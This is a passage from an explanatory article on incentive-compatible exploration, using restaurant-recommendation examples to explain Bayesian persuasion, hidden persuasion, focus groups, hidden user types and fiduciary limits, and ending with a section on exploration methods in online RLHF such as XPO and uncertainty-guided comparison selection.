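4. Everyone after that gets a recommendation for the better restaurant.

User 1 would have chosen the bistro anyway. If user 2 hears "new restaurant", she can work out that the bistro is worth at most 0.8. Every value from 0 to 0.8 is equally likely, so the bistro is now worth 0.4 on average, the same as the new restaurant, and she has no reason to prefer either. Chakarov and colleagues lower the cutoff slightly, to 0.799, which makes the new restaurant better by 0.0005. If she hears "bistro", she knows it is worth 0.9 on average and goes there.

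The site can't recommend the new restaurant to user 2 every time, because she would then learn nothing about the bistro from the recommendation. She would still expect 0.5 there and ignore the advice. The recommendation persuades her only because it lowers her estimate of the bistro. If the site published the bistro's value instead, she would try the new restaurant only when that value was below 0.4. The recommendation therefore doubles the chance that she explores, from 40% to 80%.

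User 3 could hear "new restaurant" for either of two reasons:

| Reason | Probability | Expected gain over the bistro | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 tried it and it was worth 1 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.192 |
| Nobody has tried it, because the bistro is worth more than 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.092, so she does better by going. If she hears "bistro", she can infer that user 2 tried the new restaurant and found it worthless.

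After three visits, the site has learned both values, so total expected regret is 0.508 however many users follow. That is almost as low as the 0.5 for a site that can give orders, and far below the 72 that 1,000 users lose when every result is public.

Real people may not bother to change their plans for a gain of 0.0005, so suppose they need an expected gain of at least 0.05. The site can lower user 2's cutoff to 0.7, which makes the bistro worth 0.35 on average when she hears "new restaurant". User 3 then gains about 0.08 by following the same recommendation, so the site still learns both values by the third visit. But this doesn't always work. Chakarov and colleagues construct a problem where no policy can guarantee sublinear regret if users may pick any option close enough to the best.

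### Why recommendations are enough

Slivkins shows that richer messages, such as hints about the bistro's quality, wouldn't achieve anything that recommendations can't. The site can replace each message with the name of the option the user would choose after reading it. If the new restaurant was the better choice after each of several messages, it is also the better choice for a user who knows only that she would have received one of them, so she makes the same choice as before. Economists call this argument the direct revelation principle.

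Combining messages can even increase exploration. If user 2 learned that the bistro was worth between 0.4 and 0.8, she would go there. But the site also recommends the new restaurant when the bistro is worth less than 0.4, so she can't tell the two cases apart and tries the new restaurant.

Economists study the one-round version of this problem under the name *Bayesian persuasion*. In one of Slivkins's examples, a prosecutor chooses which evidence to seek in order to make a conviction as likely as possible, while the judge wants to reach the right verdict. He also works out how far persuasion can go when option 1 has only two possible values. If the higher value is h and the two options' expected values are m₁ and m₂, the site can get the user to choose option 2 with a probability of up to

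(h − m₁) / (h − m₂).

Suppose the bistro is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8, and the new restaurant is still worth 0.4 on average. The limit is then 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, compared with 50% if the site publishes the bistro's value. The site reaches 75% by recommending the new restaurant every time the bistro is worth 0.2 and half the time when it is worth 0.8.

### Hidden persuasion

When experiences are noisy, one visit isn't enough to tell how good a restaurant is, so the site has to keep persuading people to explore. Slivkins describes a general method called *hidden persuasion*, which hides a little exploration among a lot of good advice. For each user, the site recommends whichever option it wants to explore with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best based on its data.

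Let G be the new restaurant's expected lead over the bistro, given the site's data. The recommendations are incentive-compatible if

ε < ⅓ × E[max(G, 0)].

The expected value on the right measures how much users gain from hearing that the new restaurant looks better. In the example, after one visit to the bistro, G is 0.4 minus the bistro's value. G is positive with probability 0.4 and averages 0.2 when it is, so the expected value is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The limit on ε is a third of this, or just under 2.7%.

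This limit is very conservative because it has to hold for every prior and for any way the site uses its exploratory recommendations. Suppose the site always uses them to recommend the new restaurant. Users who receive that recommendation gain 0.08 from the cases where the bistro is worth less than 0.4, and lose 0.18 × ε from the other cases, where the bistro is better by 0.3 on average. So they should follow the advice as long as ε is below 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%.

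Even at 44%, user 2 tries the new restaurant only 67% of the time, compared with 80% under the cutoff rule. The coin is as likely to steer her away from a superb bistro as from a mediocre one, while the cutoff rule steers her away only from a bistro worth 0.8 or less. The cutoff rule therefore produces more exploration for the same loss.

To use hidden persuasion repeatedly, the site first collects some visits to the bistro. It then tosses the coin for each new user and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm only on the exploratory rounds. A value of ε that works at the start keeps working, because E[max(G, 0)] can't fall as the site gathers more data.

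This approach slows learning. Slivkins proves that expected regret is at most the number of initial visits plus 1/ε times the algorithm's regret over its own rounds. With a million users and an ε of 2.67%, the algorithm gets about 26,700 rounds. If its regret is the square root of the number of rounds, its regret over those rounds is about 163. Multiplying by 1/ε, which is about 37.5, gives a bound of about 6,100 plus the initial visits. Without incentive constraints, the algorithm could use all million rounds and have a regret of 1,000.

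Regret is still sublinear, but this *price of incentives* depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large. It is especially high when users are sure of their initial opinions. Immorlica and colleagues describe a finding by Mark Sellke and Slivkins that when users' beliefs are as firm as if they had already seen M results, the number of users the site needs before both options have been tried can grow exponentially with M.

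### When nothing can persuade them

Information can't persuade anyone if no possible news about the bistro would make the new restaurant look better. Suppose everyone knows the bistro is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. Even at 0.45, it beats the 0.4 that people expect from the new restaurant. The site has only results from the bistro until someone tries the new restaurant, and none of those results would justify recommending it. Giving the same recommendation in several of these cases doesn't help either, because the bistro looks better in all of them.

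Slivkins proves that hidden persuasion works for some ε if enough results from option 1 could make option 2 look better, and that otherwise no incentive-compatible policy ever gets anyone to try option 2. When the options' values are independent, this condition holds if option 1 has any chance of being worth less than option 2's expected value. In the original example, that chance is 40%.

Correlation can also make persuasion impossible. Suppose the new restaurant belongs to the bistro's owner, and people expect it to be worth 0.1 less than the bistro, whatever the bistro is worth. News about the bistro then changes both estimates equally, so the new restaurant always looks worse, and the site would have to pay someone to go there.

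### Getting the first samples

Thompson sampling doesn't persuade anyone at first, because without data it draws its plausible values from the prior, and its recommendation gives the user no new information. After enough visits, its recommendations depend heavily on real results. Sellke and Slivkins proved that if the options' values are independent, a fixed number of initial visits to each option makes Thompson sampling incentive-compatible from then on.

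This greatly reduces the regret added by having to persuade users. As Schiffer and Sellke (2025) explain in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, the initial visits add a one-time amount of regret, and the site's regret is otherwise that of ordinary Thompson sampling. But the site still has to get those visits, either through another method of persuasion or by paying users.

Getting the initial visits can be very slow when options have many attributes. Suppose an option's value is a weighted sum of d attributes, with unknown weights that are the same for everyone. Sellke found earlier that the number of initial visits needed can grow exponentially with d. Schiffer and Sellke prove that a number polynomial in d is enough if the available options form a ball, meaning the attributes can vary continuously in every direction up to a fixed overall size.

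Their method starts with the option that looks best in advance, then finds an incentive-compatible recommendation that leans slightly in an unexplored direction. The site can use the results to justify recommending an option that leans at least twice as far, and it repeats this until it has explored the direction properly. Because the lean at least doubles each time, 20 doublings are enough even if the first recommendation leans only a millionth of the distance needed.

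This result depends on the set of options being a ball. In the earlier exponential case, the set had corners, and the option that looked best in advance was at one of them. A little new information doesn't change which corner looks best, so users have no reason to switch. On a ball, it makes a slightly different option look best. The result therefore suits a playlist, which can include a bit more jazz, better than a fixed list of restaurants. It also requires the prior to leave some chance that each direction is worth exploring.

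### What users have to take on trust

User 3 had to weigh two hidden histories to tell that the advice was good for her. Few diners would do this, and those who did would still have to believe that the site was following its announced rule. The site has a reason to cheat. Raising user 2's cutoff from 0.8 to 1 would guarantee that she explored, and she couldn't detect the change from one dinner. Slivkins adds that people may dislike being singled out for exploration or refuse advice that comes without evidence.

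*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes the need for a shared prior. Users can have different beliefs about the options, and the site's operators don't need to know any of them. The method does require users to be unsure of their exact place in the queue.

Suppose a user in the restaurant example can't tell whether she is second or third. The site always sends the second user to the new restaurant and the third to whichever restaurant proved better. The second user loses 0.1 on average by following the advice. The third user is sent to the new restaurant only if it is worth 1. This happens with probability 0.4 and gains her 0.5 on average, so her expected gain is 0.2. A user who thinks she is equally likely to be second or third should therefore follow the advice, and the site no longer needs a cutoff.

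The general argument uses *swap regret*, which measures how much better some other option would have done in the rounds where an algorithm recommended a particular one. Some algorithms keep this difference small for every option, averaged over any long enough run of users. If a user thinks she could be anywhere in such a run, her expected loss from following the advice is that same small average. With a million users, she has to be unsure of her place by well over 1,000 positions. She must also believe that each option has a real chance of being the best and that the options change slowly, if at all.

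Ramalingam and colleagues prove only that following the advice is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else follows it, no user expects to gain more than a little by doing something else. Users still have to trust that the site is running the algorithm it announced.

### Showing real reviews instead

Immorlica and colleagues respond to these doubts by showing each user the actual choices and ratings of some earlier users. The site decides whose ratings each user will see before anyone arrives, so it can't pick ratings that favor an option. If a user can see someone's rating, she can also see everything that person saw. She can therefore take the ratings at face value, without wondering what the site is hiding or why earlier users chose as they did.

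Their simplest design divides early users into many small *focus groups*. Each member sees only the ratings from earlier members of the same group. Everyone who arrives after the focus groups sees all the ratings.

Suppose restaurant A gives people a good evening 55% of the time and restaurant B 65% of the time. Users go by average ratings, assume 50% for a restaurant without any, and pick A in a tie. If all ratings are public, there is an 18% chance that nobody ever tries B. Suppose instead that the site starts with 1,000 groups of two, whose members see only each other's ratings. The first member of each group goes to A. In about 450 groups, she has a bad evening, so the second member tries B. Later users see about 450 ratings of B and 1,550 of A, almost always enough to show that B is better.

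With this design, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million users if we ignore constants and logarithms. Much of this regret comes from using the same number of focus groups no matter how different the restaurants are. A better design adds a middle level of users, each of whom sees the ratings from only some of the groups. If one restaurant is much better, these users all choose it. If the two are close, luck makes A look better in some sets of groups and B in others, so both restaurants get more visits. This lowers regret to about T^(4/7), or 2,700. With more levels, it falls to about √T, or 1,000, which is the best possible rate even for a site that can dictate users' choices.

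The groups have to stay separate. Immorlica and colleagues show that if everyone can see the ratings of a few early users, such as celebrities, those users may settle on the worse restaurant and everyone else may follow them. A little sharing between friends or relatives does little harm. In simulations, the loss of exploration was acceptable when users gave up their initial beliefs after a few ratings, but it grew quickly when those beliefs were stronger.

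Friends in different groups might also notice that the site shows them different averages for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest putting people who know each other in the same group. They add that the averages will be close once each user sees enough ratings, and that a site can announce its policy.

Selective disclosure wouldn't help in the original two-restaurant example because the bistro is worth the same to everyone, so no group can have bad luck with it. If it is worth 0.7, every user who sees a rating stays with it, and every user who sees none goes there because she expects it to be worth 0.5. The site can get someone to try the new restaurant only by making its message depend on what the bistro turned out to be worth, which selective disclosure doesn't allow.

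### Is it honest?

Suppose the bistro turns out to be worth 0.75. The site knows this but sends user 2 to a restaurant where it expects her to get only 0.4. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) says users could naturally see such advice as "a betrayal of trust".

One reply is that users gain on average. The table compares what each user can expect in the two-restaurant example if she has no information, if the site publishes every result, and if it makes recommendations:

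| User | No information | All results public | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| Each later user | 0.50 | 0.628 | 0.70 |

No user expects to do worse than she would without the site. If the site gives recommendations instead of publishing everything, users 2 and 3 lose a total of 0.116, and each later user gains 0.072. With at least five users, someone who didn't know her place in the queue would therefore prefer recommendations.

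This is less comforting for user 2. When she hears "new restaurant", there is a 50% chance that the bistro is worth less than 0.4, in which case the advice helps her by 0.2 on average. Otherwise the bistro is worth more than 0.4, and the advice leaves her 0.2 worse off on average. The two cases cancel out, so the site uses up everything she would have gained from its good advice to get her to explore.

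The site can be honest with her and announce its full rule, and she still has no better choice than to follow the advice. But incentive compatibility doesn't depend on why the site wants her to try an option. Slivkins's bound on hidden persuasion holds whatever the site does with its share of the recommendations, so the site could use that share to promote restaurants that pay it a commission. Users would still do best to follow the advice, but when the site sent them to a worse restaurant, it would be for profit instead of for useful information.

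Bahar and colleagues propose limiting how the site may use its information. The site may pick its recommendation by lottery, but the lottery's expected value, given all the site's information, must be at least as high as that of the user's *default*, the option she would choose without the site. This rule is a compromise. Under the strictest rule, the site would always recommend the option that looks best, and would learn very little.

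In their example, three options have expected values of 15, 10 and 5. The first user tries option 1, the default. If it turns out to be worth more than 10, the site can't explore at all, because both other options look worse. If it is worth 5 or less, the site can try either of them. If it is worth 8, the site can recommend option 2 with probability 0.6 and option 3 with probability 0.4, since

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

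Suppose the lottery picks option 2, which turns out to be worth 14. The site can then mix option 2 with option 3, recommending option 3 up to two-thirds of the time. A good discovery therefore allows more exploration. Bahar and colleagues design a policy that keeps this guarantee and, with enough users, does almost as well as the best such policy. They also give an incentive-compatible version.

The guarantee applies to the lottery as a whole, so the user who draws option 3 can still expect only 5, compared with 8 from the default. *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors* (2025) uses the same kind of guarantee in a model where each user sees which option the lottery picked, but not the odds, before deciding whether to accept it. Bahar and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which the recommended option itself must never look worse than the default. That would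 rule out option 3 for this user.

With only two restaurants, even the looser guarantee stops the site from exploring once the bistro is worth more than 0.4, because any lottery that includes the new restaurant then has a lower expected value than the bistro. The site can explore only when users who saw every result would have explored anyway, so the long-run loss is again 0.072 per user. Bahar and colleagues accept that in fields such as banking and health care, a site may have to follow the strictest rule and always recommend what looks best. Asking people to take a chance is easier to justify with restaurants, where they risk only a bad meal.

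## What if the system does not know who the user is or what the user has heard?

To persuade a diner to explore, a site has to predict how she will react to a recommendation. So far, this was possible because all diners wanted the same thing and knew only what the site had told them. Schiffer and Sellke mention the first condition in passing when they write that rational users always follow incentive-compatible recommendations "at least under the assumption of agent homogeneity". But on a real site, a vegan and a meat-lover may react differently to the same recommendation, and either may have already heard about the restaurant from a friend.

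### Public, reported and private types

Immorlica and colleagues study three versions of their model with vegans and meat-lovers. With *public types*, the site receives a user's type when she arrives, perhaps from her account settings. With *reported types*, it receives her type only after making its recommendation, for example from a survey after dinner. With *private types*, it never receives her type.

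If a site knows the user's type, it can recommend a single option. If not, it sends a *menu* that names an option for each type, such as "the noodle bar for vegans, the steakhouse for everyone else". A menu is incentive-compatible if users of each type do best by choosing the option it names for them.

Some types of user will never try certain options, whatever the site tells them. Immorlica and colleagues call a pair of a type and an option *explorable* if some incentive-compatible policy has a chance of ever getting a user of that type to try that option. A steakhouse might be explorable for meat-lovers but not for vegans.

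A policy is judged against the best explorable option for each type of user, meaning the best option that users of that type can be persuaded to try. This is an easier target than the best option overall. If the steakhouse has a superb vegan menu but no vegan can be persuaded to go there, the policy isn't penalized for failing to send vegans there.

### How hidden types can stop learning

One of their examples has two types of user, two options and two possible states of the world. As an illustration, suppose one chef runs both a bistro and a tasting room, and nobody knows yet whether her food is spicy or mild. She tones it down at the bistro but not at the tasting room. Half of the diners like spicy food and half like mild. Diners whose taste matches the chef's get a payoff of 3 from the bistro and 4 from the tasting room. The others get 2 from the bistro and 0 from the tasting room.

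At first, every diner expects 2.5 from the bistro and 2 from the tasting room, so the first one goes to the bistro. If types are public, her result reveals whether the chef's food is spicy. For example, if she likes spicy food and got 3, it is. From then on, the site sends diners who match the chef to the tasting room, where they get 4, and the rest to the bistro, where they get 2, for an average of 3.

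With private types, the site sees only the 3, which is equally likely to have come from a lover of spicy food and a spicy chef or from a lover of mild food and a mild chef. Even a million accurate results wouldn't help, because half of the results are 3 and half are 2 whichever way the chef cooks. The site therefore never has a reason to send anyone to the tasting room, and the average stays at 2.5. If the site knew a diner's taste, a single result from that diner would be enough to work out how the chef cooks.

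The example depends on the two types being exactly equally common. If 60% of diners liked spicy food, a spicy chef would get a 3 from 60% of them and a mild chef from 40%. A site that knew the 60% figure could identify the chef's style from 100 results with about 98% accuracy. With a 51/49 split, it would need about 10,000 results to be as accurate.

### When more types help

When types are public, adding a new type never reduces the number of explorable pairs, because the site can keep using its old policy for the old types, give users of the new type whatever looks best for them, and ignore those users' results.

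A new type of user can also make an option explorable for everyone else. When everyone knew that the bistro was worth between 0.45 and 0.55, nothing the site told diners could persuade them to try the odd new restaurant. But a lover of odd food would go there anyway, and if she found it superb, the site could recommend it to everyone. How common such diners are affects only how long this takes.

With private types, more variety may help or hurt. It still helps in the odd restaurant example, because only a lover of odd food would go there first, so her choice reveals her type. It hurts in the chef example. If all diners liked spicy food, the first bistro visit would reveal the chef's style, and diners would average 3, getting 4 from a spicy chef and 2 from a mild one. Adding an equal number of mild-food lovers whom the site can't identify lowers the spicy-food lovers' average to 2.5, because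 the site can no longer infer the chef's style from the results.

### Asking afterwards

A survey after dinner turns out to be as good in the long run as knowing the type in advance, even though it comes too late to help with that user's recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues prove this with a policy based on guessing:

1. The site guesses the user's type at random, giving every type the same chance.
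2. It sends a menu that gives the guessed type whatever a site with public types would have recommended. For each other type, the menu names the option that looks best given what everyone knew at the start and that one recommendation. The full menu therefore reveals no more than the single recommendation would have.
3. If the user then reports the guessed type, the site keeps the result. Otherwise it discards the round.

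With ten types, one guess in ten is right, so exploration takes about ten times as long. Guessing common types more often would produce more correct guesses, but it would make data on rare types even scarcer.

The policy for public types, which this one imitates, works in phases. In each phase, the site gets each type to try every option that the current information can persuade it to try. It then combines the results, which may make more pairs explorable. There can't be more useful phases than there are pairs, so 5 types and 20 options need at most 100. After that, the site recommends the best option it has found for each type. Over T users, the expected total reward is at least

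(T − C) × OPT,

where OPT is the expected reward per user from the best explorable options, and C doesn't depend on T.

C can be huge because each phase lasts until enough users of every type have arrived. If a phase needs 50 visits from a type that makes up one user in 1,000, the phase lasts about 50,000 arrivals, and 100 such phases last about 5 million. The policy also assumes that an option always gives users of the same type the same result.

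Users have no reason to lie in the survey, since they already have their recommendation, but they have little reason to answer it. On a site they use regularly, they may worry about how their answers will affect later recommendations.

### Learning when types stay hidden

If the site never learns users' types, it has to test whole menus. Several types may choose the same option from a menu, so the results are a mixture, and the site has to repeat each menu many times to estimate it. The expected total reward is then at least (T − C log T) times that of the best explorable menu. This guarantee also requires users to follow advice that may be worse than their best option by up to a fixed amount, which the site can make as small as it likes.

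*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) criticizes this policy as inefficient and extends the model to noisy results. It uses a version of Thompson sampling in which the system sends a message based on the values it draws, and each user works out her own best choice from the message.

For example, some restaurants may be fully booked on a diner's only free evening or have nothing she can eat. The site can send everyone the same ranking, and each diner can choose the highest-ranked restaurant that is possible for her, without the site knowing why she skipped those above it. People with opposite tastes need a more detailed message than a ranking. The possible tastes and values determine whether a message can tell every type of diner exactly what is best for them.

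Kalvit and colleagues prove that users do best to follow the advice once the system has enough varied early data. The amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of users, but it can be large. If each of K restaurants is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, a ranking needs roughly K³ log K early visits to each restaurant, even when diners have identical tastes. For ten restaurants, that is about 2,300 visits each, ignoring constants. The early data in their model also include users' types, which the site in the chef example doesn't have.

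### Recommendations as instruments

Hidden types can also make a bad option look good. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) cites an evaluation of a US job training program. Only 60% of workers assigned to training took it, and about 2% of the control group got training anyway. The people who chose training may already have been more productive, so comparing them with everyone else could exaggerate its benefits.

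The same thing can happen with restaurants. Suppose a new restaurant is worse than the bistro by 0.1 for everyone. Half of the diners are cheerful and always try new places. They would get 0.8 from the bistro and 0.7 from the new restaurant. The other half are gloomy and choose the bistro. They get 0.4 there and would get 0.3 from the new restaurant. If everyone chooses freely, only the cheerful diners go to the new restaurant and only the gloomy ones go to the bistro. The new restaurant then averages 0.7 and the bistro 0.4, so the worse restaurant appears to be better by 0.3.

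Now suppose the site recommends one of the two restaurants at random. Cheerful diners ignore the recommendation, but gloomy diners follow it.

| Recommendation | Cheerful diners get | Gloomy diners get | Average | Share who go to the new restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New restaurant | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Bistro | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 50% |

Recommending the new restaurant lowers the average by 0.05 and raises the share of diners who go there by 0.5. Dividing the first change by the second gives

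−0.05 / 0.5 = −0.1,

which is the true difference between the restaurants. Statisticians call this ratio the *Wald estimator* and the random recommendation an *instrumental variable*. It works because the recommendation has nothing to do with a diner's mood, and affects her evening only by changing where she goes.

The recommendation has to change some people's choices, but at first it won't, because users know the site has no information. Ngo and colleagues therefore start by letting everyone choose freely. The site then checks whether the new restaurant leads by more than luck and the difference between the two groups could plausibly explain. If so, it recommends the new restaurant to the next group of users, and otherwise only to a few of them at random. As with hidden persuasion, gloomy diners follow the recommendation if the random share is small enough.

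The site now has a rough estimate of the difference. It alternates its recommendations between the two restaurants until one clearly looks better, then recommends that one to everyone else. As the estimate improves, more types of diner find the advice worth following, and eventually all of them do. Regret grows roughly as √T. If the cheerful diners never started following recommendations, they would keep going to the worse restaurant and regret would be linear in T.

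With this method, the site doesn't have to persuade everyone from the start. A policy that persuades everyone has to suit the most stubborn type, so it can explore only rarely. *Incentivizing Bandit Exploration*, an earlier version of the work by Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, shows the advantage in a case where two types prefer the same option but one is easier to persuade. The site can start with that type and use what it learns to persuade the other. However, the estimate is less precise when few people comply. If 10% of users follow the recommendations, the site needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision as it would if everyone did.

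The method assumes that the difference between the options is the same for everyone, so it corrects for people who enjoy everything more but not for people who want different things. Suppose the new restaurant were better by 0.2 for cheerful diners and still worse by 0.1 for gloomy ones. It would be better by 0.05 on average, but the estimate would still be −0.1, because the recommendation changed only the gloomy diners' choices. The site would then recommend the bistro to everyone.

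### What users have heard elsewhere

Even if the site knows exactly what a diner likes, it may not know what her friends have told her. Chakarov and colleagues add this possibility to the example of the bistro and the odd new restaurant by giving each user a 50% chance of seeing all earlier results.

If the site knows who has seen them, it can recommend the option that looks best to those users and run its usual three-visit scheme on everyone else. This still works but takes about twice as long.

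If the site can't tell informed users from uninformed ones, its recommendation has to be right for both. Suppose the bistro is worth 0.7. An informed user would lose 0.3 on average by going to the new restaurant, so the site can't recommend the new restaurant to anyone. The same is true whenever the bistro is worth more than 0.4, so the long-run loss is 0.072 per user, as it was when every result was public.

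This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it assumes that every recommendation must suit everyone who might receive it. The site could instead recommend the new restaurant and let informed users ignore the advice. A user who has heard nothing can reason as before and go. Half of the users are uninformed, so the site needs only two such recommendations on average before someone accepts. If just 1% were uninformed, it would need about 100, but that number would not grow with the number of users. But if everyone sees every result, nobody will accept and the loss is unavoidable.

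### Avoiding only what is clearly worse

To analyze such a policy, Chakarov and colleagues replace obedience with the weaker assumption that users may choose any option that isn't *dominated*. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on average in every scenario consistent with what the user knows, and better in at least one. The site can send any message, but it has to keep regret sublinear whichever undominated options users choose.

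This assumption avoids a calculation that users may be unable to make. Someone who gets a recommendation would otherwise have to consider what earlier users did, which may depend on what they had heard or how they chose between equally good options. She may have no way to put probabilities on either.

A small example shows how a site can still guide such users. Suppose the bistro is worth exactly 0.5 and the new restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the first user might choose either. The site announces that it will tell the second user what the new restaurant was worth if the first user tries it, and a random number between 0.5 and 1 if she goes to the bistro.

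Suppose the second user hears "0.8". Either the new restaurant is worth 0.8, or nobody has tried it and it is worth 0.5 on average. In both cases it is at least as good as the bistro, and in one it is better, so the bistro is dominated and she goes to the new restaurant. If she hears a number below 0.5, someone must have tried the new restaurant. Either way, the site knows both values after two visits.

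The weaker assumption fails when users have too many defensible choices. In another of the paper's examples, either option 1 is worth 0.5 and option 2 is worth 0, or the reverse, and nobody knows how likely each case is. Option 3 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 0.55. Since either of the first two options might be worth 0, a cautious user can always justify option 3. If everyone does this and option 3 is worth only 0.25, each user gets 0.25 less than the best option would give, and nobody learns which of the first two is better. If users followed any recommendation that wasn't clearly bad, the site could find out by sending one person to option 1.

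The same can happen when people are indifferent to small gains. Suppose option 1 is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.45 or 0.525. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.4875. If people ignore differences of up to 0.1, they may all choose option 2, and then nobody finds out whether option 1 is worth 1.

In all these examples, each option gives the same result every time. Chakarov and colleagues leave noisy results as an open problem.

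### Would people follow such advice?

Immorlica and colleagues assume that users are perfectly rational and that the site sticks to its announced rule. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealized, but write that some ability to commit to a rule "appears necessary to make any progress".

Commitment is more plausible in medical trials, which Slivkins described to Microsoft Research as an especially promising application. Researchers usually fix a trial's protocol in advance, and outsiders can check it, whereas a restaurant site can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone. But patients in a trial may share information with each other, and the protocol can't prevent that.

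Ramalingam and colleagues don't assume that users share a prior, but each user must still expect the others to follow the advice, because the algorithm's performance depends on whether they do. Users in the model can disagree about which restaurant is better, but they don't have different tastes.

Kalvit and colleagues' guarantee relies only on the early data, so a user still does best to follow the advice even if everyone since that data was collected has ignored it. This makes the guarantee more suitable for a site where many people don't read the recommendations, provided the site can get the early data.

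In some laboratory experiments where participants chose repeatedly among uncertain options, advice from an algorithm improved their choices. But they were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, possibly because they took its consistency as a sign of expertise. They were no more willing to follow an algorithm when it explored about as much as they did.

These experiments don't directly test the theory, in which each person chooses once and can't see how the advice changes over time. But they suggest a problem for sites with regular users. A diner who sees the site recommend the bistro on Monday and an untried restaurant on Tuesday may decide that its advice is unreliable, even if each recommendation was worth following at the time.

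## What happens when an AI assistant learns from its own users?

A restaurant site has to persuade diners to visit an untried restaurant. An AI assistant's developer has an easier task, because the assistant can give an unusual answer to whoever asked the question. But the developer learns only about answers the assistant writes, and training on feedback tends to make those answers more alike.

In online RLHF, the developer keeps updating the model on people's choices between its answers. The kinds of answer people pick become more common, so people compare them more often. An answer the model almost never writes gets no votes, even if many users would prefer it.

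### The answers nobody sees

The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this worse or better depending on its weight, τ (tau). If training worked perfectly, the model would give each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward / τ).

A small τ lets training change the model a lot. Suppose that when users ask about compound interest, the starting model nearly always gives the formula, but in one answer out of 100,000 it tells a story about a snowball. Users prefer the story by 1 unit of reward. With τ = 0.05, training should multiply the odds of the story by e^20, or about 485 million, so the model should then tell it 99.98% of the time. But 1,000 comparisons involve only 2,000 answers, which have a 98% chance of not including the story at all.

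Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because it relies on the model's own randomness to produce something new. They construct a problem with just two possible answers in which an online version of DPO may stay well short of the best result for

½ × e^(1/(8τ))

rounds. That is about 260 rounds when τ is 0.02, 134,000 when it is 0.01 and 36 billion when it is 0.005.

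With a stronger penalty, the story matters less. If τ is 0.2, even perfect training would raise its share only to 0.15%, so missing it barely affects the developer's own measure. This helps explain how *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) can prove that a model learns efficiently without any added exploration. Its experiments used small simulated problems with six options, where the model soon finds any good option. A strong penalty lowers the standard the model has to meet, but it doesn't help the users who would have liked the story.

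### Adding exploration

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, a rater compares an answer from the current model with one from the starting model. The extra term pushes the current model to assign less probability to the starting model's answers and more to other answers. Raters vote these new answers down if they are bad, but if they are good, the model has found something it would otherwise have missed. The term works much like the bonus that UCB gives to rarely tried restaurants.

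The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well a single mix of answers could cover everything the model might learn to write, and it doesn't grow exponentially as τ shrinks. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. But the extra term makes the training problem harder to solve, and the bound on the number of comparisons still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as methods without deliberate exploration while using significantly fewer comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different way of sampling answers and proves a regret bound that is polynomial in every parameter of the model.

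Some exploration bonuses fail to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, studied bonuses that raise the reward for answers the best-scoring model would give. That model is penalized for moving away from the starting model, so it stays close, and the bonus ends up rewarding answers similar to the starting model's. Li, Oh and Li prove that such a bonus has no effect under the usual penalty, and that under several alternatives it favors answers the starting model already gives. Earlier methods, including XPO, worked in practice because they used approximations that changed the formula.

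Li and colleagues' corrected bonus depends directly on how rarely the model gives an answer. It made little difference on general prompts, where the best version raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for one language model and from 73.1% to 75.0% for another, as judged by a reward model. The wording of the answers was barely more varied. The bonus helped more on math problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. After training, the share of test problems with at least one correct solution in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%. Exploration is most useful when good answers are rare, but only the user can say whether the snowball story helped, whereas a computer can check a math answer.

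The largest reported gains come from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, and each network predicted which answer in a pair would win. They then collected a judgment on the pair where the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, this method would choose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

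With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this approach matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model after every batch of 64 prompts, which helped even without the 100 networks. Asghari and colleagues predict that the approach would need only a million comparisons to match offline RLHF with a billion, but this extrapolates the fitted curves far beyond the data.

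A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in these experiments, so the system was learning the preferences of one simulated judge. Real users disagree, and the method doesn't look for disagreement among them. If half of users prefer each answer in a pair, the 100 networks will eventually all predict 50%, and the system will stop asking about that pair without learning that there are two groups of users. The method also chooses only among the 16 answers the model has written. The chance that the snowball story is one of them is 0.016% for each prompt, unless training on other prompts makes such stories more common.

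### Why the answers become more alike

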